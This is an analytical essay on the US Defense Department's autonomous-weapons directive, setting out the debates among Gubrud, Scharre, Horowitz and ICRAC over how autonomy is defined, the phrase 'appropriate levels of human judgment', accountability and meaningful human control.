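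The Harpy is better evidence for her view. She reported that it counted as semi-autonomous, while Scharre and Horowitz used it as their leading example of a weapon that selects its own targets. If specialists could put the same weapon in opposite categories, the 2012 definitions were not clear enough. A year later, in *Distinguishing autonomous from automatic weapons*, Roff (2016) asked what "select" and "intervention" mean in the Pentagon's definition.

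### Gubrud's alternative

Gubrud proposed counting any weapon that completes an engagement without further human intervention as autonomous, regardless of who selected the target. He called this approach "autonomy without mystery". Under it, a weapon that does what its operator wanted has not malfunctioned, but it is still autonomous.

He called a weapon "nearly autonomous" if it automates most of targeting and firing but still needs a person for some of it. He also worried about these weapons, because a developer could easily remove the need for an operator's "Go" and an operator who just approves the machine's choices has no meaningful control.

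Under this definition, many missiles already in service are autonomous. Gubrud accepted that no one could plausibly propose to ban them all. A treaty could exempt existing weapons, but he preferred to list the kinds of autonomous weapon that would remain legal and set limits on each. The table shows how the 2012 directive and his proposals apply to five kinds of weapon.

| Weapon | 2012 directive | Gubrud's definition | Gubrud's treaty |
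|---|---|---|---|
| Automated defense against incoming munitions | Autonomous, human-supervised | Autonomous | Allowed with supervision, a limited range and no automatic return fire |
| Weapon that needs only a "Go" | Semi-autonomous | Nearly autonomous | Allowed if an accountable operator makes each targeting decision |
| Lock-on-after-launch homing missile | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous | No specific exception |
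| LRASM | Semi-autonomous, according to the Pentagon | Autonomous | Banned, or at least strictly limited |
| LOCAAS | Autonomous, on Scharre and Horowitz's reading | Autonomous | Banned, or at least strictly limited |

The operator of a nearly autonomous weapon would have to act deliberately at every decision to proceed, including when choosing between targets and judging whether the sensor data showed the selected target. An encrypted record of the decision and the data behind it would let inspectors verify that a person had been in control.

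Scharre and Horowitz thought any definition covering many existing weapons was "almost certainly wrong", since people who worry about autonomous weapons are mostly worried about future ones. Gubrud's exceptions partly answer this objection, because they let him call a weapon autonomous without wanting to ban it, much as a law can define firearms broadly and still permit some of them.

But the exceptions he lists cover missiles that guide themselves to geographic coordinates, not ordinary homing missiles that search for a moving target. He also wants to forbid autonomous systems from seeking "generic target classes", including classes defined by physical characteristics. Read strictly, this would ban the Wren, which homed on propeller noise. Exempting existing weapons would allow today's missiles but not their replacements. To allow a new homing missile and still ban LRASM, negotiators would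 probably have to limit how long a weapon may search and over how large an area, the same factors Scharre and Horowitz use to separate homing from loitering.

Gubrud's test does have the practical advantage that a record can establish whether a person acted after launch. It is much harder for an outsider to check whether a weapon's makers intended it to attack only selected targets.

### The loophole after 2023

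Outsiders can judge the new definitions mainly by comparing the two texts. Based on that comparison, the Department of Defense closed only part of the loophole.

The clearest improvement in the new directive is its definition of "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks". A general class or a particular model of tank does not qualify. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, called this the directive's most significant clarification. Under this definition, a weapon sent to find any tank in an area, as LOCAAS would have been, is not semi-autonomous. Neither is a Harpy sent to attack any hostile radar. The definition also addresses Roff's worry about training data, because a person who chooses example images of tanks has chosen a type of target rather than a discrete group.

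The rule that weapons with an autonomous mode need review also narrows the loophole, because a manufacturer can no longer avoid review by promising that operators will use only the semi-autonomous mode. The Pentagon must also require program offices to document why a weapon is exempt, both before formal development and before fielding. Scharre described this as adding a box to check, so that no weapon escapes review because nobody considered whether it needed one. An office could still interpret the exemption broadly, but there would be a record of its reasoning.

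The word "intended" remains in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon and also appears in the new rule about modes. A weapon that could work alone after a small software change may therefore still count as semi-autonomous until someone makes the change, at which point the 2023 directive would require a review. Gubrud's objection still holds for the period before the change, when the military could buy and deploy large numbers of such weapons without the three officials considering them.

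The 2023 directive drops the rule on lost communications. Its new rule about modes may cover some of the same cases, because a drone designed to pick new targets after losing contact would seem to have an autonomous mode. But the 2012 directive required designers to prevent this behavior, while the 2023 version requires a review only if someone intends the behavior.

The definition of target selection also changed, from the "determination" that a target should be attacked to the "identification" of a target for attack. The change may have been only stylistic, but semi-autonomous weapons are allowed to identify potential targets by themselves, so the new word makes it harder to tell the machine's work from the operator's.

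### The 2026 debate

The revision the White House ordered in June 2026 has reopened these questions. In a Just Security article that July, Noah Tan argued that the definitions need tightening but not replacing. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The formation was clearly a specific target group, but the directive leaves unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for the individual tanks. If it may, the drones must identify which tanks belonged to the formation, which is the kind of judgment Gubrud worried about with LRASM.

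Tan also reports that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. One apparent example is the Altius drone, made by the defense company Anduril. It can recognize and track targets and coordinate attacks with other drones. Anduril has marketed it as supervised by an operator, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision to attack. As Tan describes it, the Altius closely resembles what Gubrud called a nearly autonomous weapon.

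In 2015 Horowitz and Scharre tried to sharpen the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, but Horowitz has since shifted his emphasis. In October 2026 he and Lauren Kahn argued, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, that lawmakers and the public need to understand how autonomous a weapon is, not whether it is autonomous. A scale would describe LRASM or the Altius better than either label. But the Pentagon would still have to decide which weapons go to senior review, so it would need to set a threshold on the scale, perhaps based on how long a weapon may search or how large an area it may cover.

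## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive requires designers to build both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In the 2013 article that ICRAC reposted, Gubrud called this rule the centerpiece of the directive and complained that the text never defines the phrase.

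### Where the phrase appears

The 2023 directive opens its policy section by requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" and repeats the phrase for later stages of a weapon's life. The military services must certify that operators are trained to exercise this judgment, and senior reviewers check for such judgment at both stages of their review.

Neither version says which levels are appropriate. The 2023 glossary has an entry for "state transition matrix" but none for human judgment.

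A weapon complies if it allows people to exercise judgment, so the rule binds designers more than commanders. A separate rule requires commanders and operators to use these weapons with "appropriate care" and to obey the law of war. For weapons that use artificial intelligence, the department's ethical principles add that personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care". This obliges people to exercise judgment, but it is just as vague about how much. The judgment must also concern "the use of force", which could mean a whole mission rather than each target.

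### Gubrud's reading

Gubrud concluded that "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not always require a person to make the decision to kill another person. On his reading, sending out a robot and letting it pick its own targets could count as enough judgment.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter also noticed the vagueness, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva in November 2012 that the phrase "leaves a lot open to interpretation". A commenter under her post, apparently Gubrud, predicted that Pentagon officials would use the phrase to say that well-informed commanders were weighing the risk to civilians in every case, and that they would talk about naval combat and hunting radars and rocket launchers, not about fighting in cities.

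To see how much the phrase permits, suppose a commander wants to destroy rocket launchers hidden along a road between two villages and has an armed drone that can recognize launchers by itself.

If an operator must approve each target, the drone sends the operator a picture of every launcher it finds and fires only after approval. The drone is then semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, as long as it has no autonomous mode. The operator judges each launcher and whatever else is in the picture. The directive doesn't specify how long the operator must look or how much they must know about the surroundings.

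If an operator supervises the drone, it attacks each launcher it finds unless the operator stops it. This use requires senior review, but the reviewing officials could accept the operator's power to intervene as an appropriate level of judgment. Under the 2023 glossary, operators of a supervised weapon must be able to stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but the glossary doesn't specify how much time they must have to do so.

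If a person only authorizes the drone's launch, the commander picks the stretch of road and the hours of the search, and nobody sees a launcher before the drone fires at it. This too requires senior review, and under the 2023 text the drone must stay within the area and time the commander intended. But the phrase itself doesn't rule out the mission, because the commander has judged how well the drone works and how likely civilians are to be near the road. Gubrud's reading therefore seems correct. About the only weapon the phrase clearly excludes is one that could start using force without anyone's authorization.

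### The American case for the phrase

Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, reads it much as Gubrud does. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) says the text intentionally omits any requirement for a human in the loop. In his account, it requires an informed human decision before the use of force, for which someone is accountable.

One of Horowitz's examples is a future air-to-air missile that finds its target with computer vision and that nobody can call back. A commander has authorized the use of force and an operator has fired the missile, so people have exercised judgment at both levels. His harder example is a robotic aircraft sent to attack enemy bombers in an active war zone. The aircraft would identify the bombers and launch missiles at them, and the only human judgment would be the commander's decision to send it. Horowitz thinks this is acceptable, although it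 is almost exactly what Gubrud had warned about.

American officials argue that the right amount of judgment depends on the situation. The journal article *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* quotes a paper that the US delegation submitted to the UN talks in Geneva in 2018. The delegation called "appropriate" a flexible term because the level of judgment could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon, some of which a computer might perform better than a person. The article also quotes the Congressional Research Service, which explains that the phrase requires broader human involvement in deciding when, where, how and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

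Horowitz adds that the United States rejects the rival phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies a degree of supervision that many existing guided weapons don't meet, let alone unguided ones.

The variety of weapons is a good reason not to demand the same supervision for a missile interceptor and a robotic tank, but a weaker reason for having no minimum at all. The United States sets a minimum for nuclear weapons. Its 2022 policy review promises to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions. Horowitz defends this exception by citing the unique destructive power of nuclear weapons, but a government could also set a lower minimum for other weapons, such as those that attack people.

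Appropriate judgment also depends on how informed the decision has to be. A commander who sends aircraft against bombers over an empty ocean knows most of what matters in advance, but one who sends the drone up the road doesn't know who will be standing beside a launcher when the drone finds it. Horowitz seems to accept this difference. His rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons are easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield, and he expects an autonomous tank to need a lot of human oversight. The directive contains no such rule, though the officials must separately consider risks to non-targets.

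### What changed in 2023

The central phrase did not change. Scharre noted that it had become a centerpiece of the American position at the United Nations and that altering it would have been very significant. The department did qualify the check before formal development, which now covers whether people could exercise appropriate judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive* warns that the military may later use the weapon in ways nobody envisioned. The directive partly guards against this by requiring combatant commanders to use weapons consistently with their design, testing and approval, and by leaving the qualification out of the check before fielding.

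The revision also replaced "human operator" with "operator" in the definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* considers this significant because a person might switch on a non-human operator that then activates the weapon. The glossary defines an operator as "a person", but the article argues that a company can legally be a person and can let AI make its decisions. The article quotes Scharre's response: "No need to worry about bots controlling bots!"

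If the article were right, the change would matter most for the boundary between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A weapon that took its targets from another program might then count as semi-autonomous and not need senior review.

But this reading is strained. The federal statute that the article cites for its broad sense of "person" deals with intercepting communications. The directive also requires the services to train operators and give them controls they can readily understand, which makes little sense if the operator is a company. Its central rule still calls for human judgment. The 2012 glossary already defined an operator as a person, so "human" was probably redundant. Restoring the word would still be an easy way to end the argument.

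### Who answers for an unlawful killing

Gubrud also worried about holding people responsible for judgments that the weapon carries out. In November 2012 he observed that making commanders and operators legally responsible gives the Pentagon a strong defense. If critics prove that a robot cannot tell civilians from soldiers, officials can reply that telling them apart is the commander's job. By 2013 he expected this responsibility to disappear in practice, with officials blaming "technical failures" for unintended atrocities.

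He cited no case in which this had happened, but it is easy to imagine because the 2023 definitions include human error, enemy decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure. Investigators could therefore describe almost any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon as a failure. According to *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive*, the law of war generally treats honest and reasonable accidents as lawful. A commander who relied on a weapon that three senior officials had approved would have a good argument that the mistake was reasonable. Under the directive, several people could be responsible for such a killing without any of them being punishable.

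A 2013 HuffPost opinion article was more favorable at first. Its author had worried about who would be responsible for unintended engagements, and called the directive "a welcomed first step" because it assigns testing, training and writing doctrine to particular offices. The article then sharply criticized the directive for letting the three reviewing officials override the safeguards without involving the Secretary of Defense or the president. That criticism misdescribes the senior review, in which the officials are supposed to confirm the safeguards. Assigning duties to offices also doesn't fully resolve the worry about responsibility, because knowing which office had to test a weapon does not settle who should answer for a particular death.

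ICRAC considers accountability necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. In an August 2018 speech to the Geneva talks, included in ICRAC's *Statements* (2025), Sharkey said that someone must also recognize the target as a human being and reflect on whether the killing is justified.

### ICRAC and meaningful human control

ICRAC prefers the standard of "meaningful human control", a phrase that CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, traces to supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) derives the standard from two premises: that people broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates it should be pressed, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not really in control.

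The committee has criticized the Pentagon's phrase directly. In Geneva in April 2018, ICRAC (2018) listed "appropriate human judgement" among terms too coarse to describe the control of weapons. In March 2019, ICRAC (2019) included "appropriate levels of human judgement" among the "gross terms" it was glad to see states move beyond. In August 2018, the political theorist Elke Schwarz, delivering a statement for the committee, warned against mistaking weapons review and good design for human control. This is probably the committee's most relevant objection to the directive, which relies heavily on review and design.

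ICRAC proposed three conditions instead:

- A commander or operator has full awareness of the target area for every attack and can react to changes since the planning.
- That person takes an active part in every attack, with enough time to think about the target, the need to attack it and the likely harm to others.
- Someone can quickly suspend or abort every attack.

Horowitz's complaint about unrealistic standards is partly persuasive here. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, so an army that met the third condition for every attack would have to give up many ordinary weapons. ICRAC introduced the conditions in 2018 with the word "ideally" and in 2019 called them a starting point for discussion. The conditions are easier to defend as rules for weapons that search for targets, because the situation can change a lot between the launch and the attack.

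Sharkey (2018), then ICRAC's chair, explained the psychological reasoning behind his *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. He distinguished fast, automatic thinking from slow deliberation. When people think automatically, they suppress doubt, invent intentions and ignore missing evidence. They may mistake a man firing a rifle for an enemy when he is shooting at a wolf that is hunting his goats. People also tend to accept what a computer suggests, which psychologists call automation bias. Sharkey ranked five levels of control on this basis, and the last column of the table matches them to the drone mission.

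| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict | Drone mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack | Ideal | None of the three versions |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | None of the three versions |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable | A person approves each target |
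| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time for a veto | Unacceptable | A person supervises |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks alone | Unacceptable | A person only authorizes the launch |

Sharkey thus rejects even the version that the directive exempts from senior review. He bases his case against Level 3 on an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings with software for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong. For Level 4, he cites the Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three airmen.

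This is good evidence that approval can become a formality, but it doesn't prove that approval always fails. An operator with a clear picture and ten minutes to study it may deliberate as well as someone choosing from a list. Time and information seem to matter more than the order in which the person and the program act. In April 2025 ICRAC made a similar point about software that speeds up target selection, saying that it makes human judgment impossible or meaningless in practice.

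ICRAC's own literature also supports varying the level of control. In a working paper for ICRAC, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) proposed "if-then" rules. The "if" part would describe the mission, the place and the weapon's task, and the "then" part would state what kind of shared control the law requires for each use. The American delegation likewise says that the right level depends on context, but Amoroso and Tamburrini want rules that set the level in advance, while the directive leaves it to the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate.

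### Suchman on situational awareness

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology and ICRAC member, gives a reason why judgment before launch may not be enough. The law of war requires soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants, but it defines a civilian essentially as someone who is not a combatant. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, Suchman (2016) told delegates in Geneva that nobody can turn this definition into an algorithm for recognizing civilians. Legal and military rules are deliberately open-ended, and they work because people interpret them on the spot. A commander who authorizes a mission hours earlier cannot do this, and she argued that the machine can't either.

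Her argument is about human targets and places with people in them. She set aside defenses that respond to unambiguous signals from an uninhabited device, so her argument gives little reason to object to a gun that shoots down missiles.

In 2016 she thought that human-level discrimination with common-sense reasoning looked computationally intractable, but AI has since advanced too far to safely assume that. Her point about testing holds up better. Engineers can verify that software follows its specification, but simulated tests cannot guarantee that it will suit a real battlefield, where opponents work hard to defeat the specification's assumptions.

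Suchman has since questioned whether control of weapons is the right subject. Her chapter in Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) repeats the earlier argument but adds that "meaningful human control" rests on the assumption that commanders can control war rationally. Citing the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which went ahead despite enormous public protests, she argues that citizens also need control over whether a war begins. No definition of "appropriate levels" could meet that demand, because the directive covers only how the military builds and uses its weapons.

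### The compromise wording in Geneva

The negotiators' draft in Geneva now combines the rival terms as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Speaking for ICRAC in May 2025, Asaro welcomed a passage that used this phrase because it would have a human assess the legal and ethical effects of a weapon selecting and engaging targets. He also accepted that regulated weapons could autonomously target objects that are military by nature, such as military vehicles, if people could safely supervise the weapons, but he ruled out weapons that target people.

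This is more permissive than Sharkey's levels and might allow the supervised version of the drone mission, at least away from the villages. It is also less strict than ICRAC's 2019 remark that countries wanting genuine human control would not use autonomous weapons.

The compromise does not settle the disagreement between Gubrud and Horowitz. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that delegates were still discussing whether the new wording requires direct control. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) said it cared less about the term than about what the term described, and asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control.
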